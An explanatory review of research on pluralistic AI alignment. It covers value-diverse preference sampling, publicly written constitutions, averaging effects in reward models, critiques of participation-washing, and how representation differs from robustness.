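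### Choosing among four similar answers

Developers often teach a chatbot what people prefer by generating several answers to a request and asking people to pick the best one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that this can hide what people want, no matter how varied the group is, because they can choose only from the answers they are shown.

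The researchers, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Three were prepared answers that differed in their values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Most requests tested people's values on one of two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

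People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

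This doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what the models write, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer, and those are the cases in which people were happiest with a typical model. Some of the variation in people's scores is also due to chance. Each person saw about 14 requests on the two scales, or about seven per scale if the researchers divided them evenly, whereas each model answered all of them. If people picked at random among the three prepared answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for a model that answered at random. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

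That shared leaning makes ordinary sampling a poor way to learn about minority preferences. Suppose a model gives a religious answer 4% of the time when someone is struggling with a loss. If a developer draws four answers independently, the chance that at least one is religious is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, a labeller who wants comfort from their faith has to choose among secular answers, however many religious labellers the developer recruits.

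Zhang and colleagues found rates like these in practice. On average, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these rates to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably produce more varied values.

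They also tested whether Llama models could learn each kind of value from the resulting choices. With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, the rate expected by chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, they beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so these tests show what a model can learn from each kind of data, but not whether people liked the outcome.

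The researchers then used the new method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can study how people disagree about the same request. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) later built another preference dataset from a nationally representative survey of values.

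### Asking the public for rules

Some developers have a model judge its own answers during training against a constitution, a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of public involvement, in which researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. (One of the researchers, Divya Siddarth, had also co-written *How AI Fails Us*.) The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, 275 statements remained.

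Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second group

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, a threshold they chose so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's existing one. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group supported would score 0.60 and be excluded, even though about 86% of participants would agree with it.

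*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, which isn't quite right because the smaller group could block a principle that most participants wanted. But it couldn't add one that the larger group disliked, and a minority too small to form its own group could do neither.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. Its answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to take a side. The participants may have wanted this, since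 their principles emphasised impartiality and people don't necessarily want a chatbot to share their politics.

The lower bias is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that consulting the public caused it, because Anthropic's staff might have written the same principles themselves. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles.

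OpenAI, a larger company, has since tried something similar in more countries. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to up to 20 requests. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time on average, and most differences were over politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

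After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, says that companies don't seem to have meaningfully adopted efforts to make alignment more democratic. That is a little harsh, since the study did change OpenAI's rules. But the participants had no vote on the changes, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them.

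### How averaging restores uniformity

Collecting varied preferences doesn't help much if a developer then trains one model to satisfy the average person. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a secular answer and 40% prefer a religious one. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the secular answer a higher reward by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds that the model gives the secular answer by

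e^(0.41/β)

where β measures how strongly the developer discourages the model from changing its original behaviour. If the model started by giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up giving the secular one 98% of the time. With less varied labellers, 90% of whom preferred the secular answer, the figure would be almost 100%. The wider panel would have changed the data a great deal and the model hardly at all.

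Larger random samples can make different companies' models more alike. Suppose 60% of a population prefers one of two answers. If two companies each ask 21 randomly chosen people and follow the majority, they will reach different answers 29% of the time. If each asks 1,001 people, they will almost never differ. Wider recruitment could still correct a bias that every company shares, but this would make the models more representative without making them more varied.

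Keeping the 60/40 split as a soft label doesn't determine which answer to give a particular person. A model that chose at random in those proportions would give people the kind of answer they didn't want 48% of the time, compared with 40% if it always followed the majority. Variety helps here only if people can choose between the answers or the model can predict which one they want.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of averaging when working with OpenAI's own data. Participants in OpenAI's study had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each request. The researchers released a full set, which includes conflicting criteria, and a shorter set with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include Islamic context and another was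 to avoid religious commentary, and the shorter set includes neither. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter set often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

On new answers, scores from either set of criteria matched the crowd's average ranking about three-quarters of the time, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. Dropping the minority criteria made almost no difference, which isn't surprising because the scores from the full set also averaged people's ratings.

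*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement in a model's constitution by marking each part as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested part would include the minority's wording alongside the main one, with equal standing. The model could then describe both views, use the minority's version where it applies, or refer the question to a person. However, the paper leaves that choice to the developer, and if the developer always used the main version, the model would again give only one set of answers.

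### Unpaid work and cosmetic consultation

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at commercial AI companies and three outside experts about public participation. The interviewees said participation was expensive and responsibility for it was often unclear. Many staff lacked the skills to work with communities over a long period, and some worried about exploiting them. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, partly because rivals could use it. General-purpose models made participation harder still, because it is difficult to say whom a model with no specific use will affect.

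One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before the trials by Anthropic and OpenAI. But most interviewees volunteered because they were familiar with participation, so participation was probably no more common elsewhere in the industry.

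Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, object that much participation is simply work, often done without pay or consent. People whose photographs ended up in ImageNet contributed to every system built on it, and anyone who identifies pictures to prove they are human also produces training data. Consultation can also be cosmetic, if experts hold a workshop and then ignore what people said. Sloane and colleagues call such misuse "participation-washing". They want companies to ask for consent, pay people, design consultations for each setting, and build long-term partnerships. They think this approach conflicts with the industry's aim of selling one product everywhere.

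Paying people is the easiest of these demands to meet. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, but pay doesn't give annotators any say in what a company builds.

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes that communities share in decisions throughout a system's life, from defining the problem to maintaining the system. Communities would have a veto, and the budget would cover costs such as childcare and travel. A veto could reduce monoculture directly, because a community could refuse the model that its neighbours use, though it could also choose the same one. The proposal is untested. It draws on earlier research and four workshops in Montréal, whose 20 participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates.

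Participatory design can be done on a small scale. A longer version of *Going public* (Groves, 2023) describes a three-day workshop in which trans and non-binary people designed a prototype voice assistant called Syb and made all the decisions. This is much harder for a foundation model, which may affect millions of people who want different things.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that AI itself can make it possible to consult far more people. This is a good reply to the objection about cost, but a company can still ignore the results, however many people it consults.

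Other proposals would give the public real power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions, and that companies adopt one of them if they want certain federal contracts. Frazier expects other customers to favour the same standards. If he is right, citizens would have much more influence, but most leading models might follow one of three documents. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would go further by having a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, set the pace of development.

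### Representation is not robustness

The trials measured quite different things, and few of their measurements bear on fragility:

| Study | Main measurements | Closest test of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Range of values in answers, and whether models could learn them | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Bias, accuracy, political opinions and raters' preferences | Raters' attempts to provoke harmful answers |
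| OpenAI | Agreement between participants and its rules | None |
| Hitzig and colleagues | How well criteria predict people's rankings | New answers and new participants, to test the criteria |
| Beltoft and colleagues | Stability of a constitution in a simulation | Bad-faith participants, to test the process |

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing a model's robustness, and their result doesn't favour participation. The public model scored 22 Elo points lower than the other model on harmlessness, which means raters would prefer the other model about 53% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant.

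Beltoft and colleagues call their process robust because the simulated constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding body. This result is about the process, and a model trained on the constitution could still be easy to fool.

None of the trials measured whether involving different people led models to make different mistakes or made them less likely to collude. Models with different values can easily share mistakes. One version of Llama might offer a grieving person prayers and another secular comfort, yet both could recommend the same wrong dose of a medicine. The earlier image experiments tested soft labels on unfamiliar cases, but they changed how researchers used people's answers without changing who gave them.

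Participation is more likely to reduce fragility when it brings in knowledge that developers lack. A nurse, for example, might know that a portable scanner blurs images when its battery is low, and could tell the developer to include such images in the training data. Mushkani and colleagues cite studies suggesting that involving frontline users in fields such as logistics and medicine can improve performance and reveal risks that developers miss. Researchers could test whether wider labelling has a similar benefit by training two models that differ only in their labels, with one set from a varied panel and the other from an equally large but narrow one. They could then compare the models' accuracy on unfamiliar cases and count the mistakes each shares with other companies' models.
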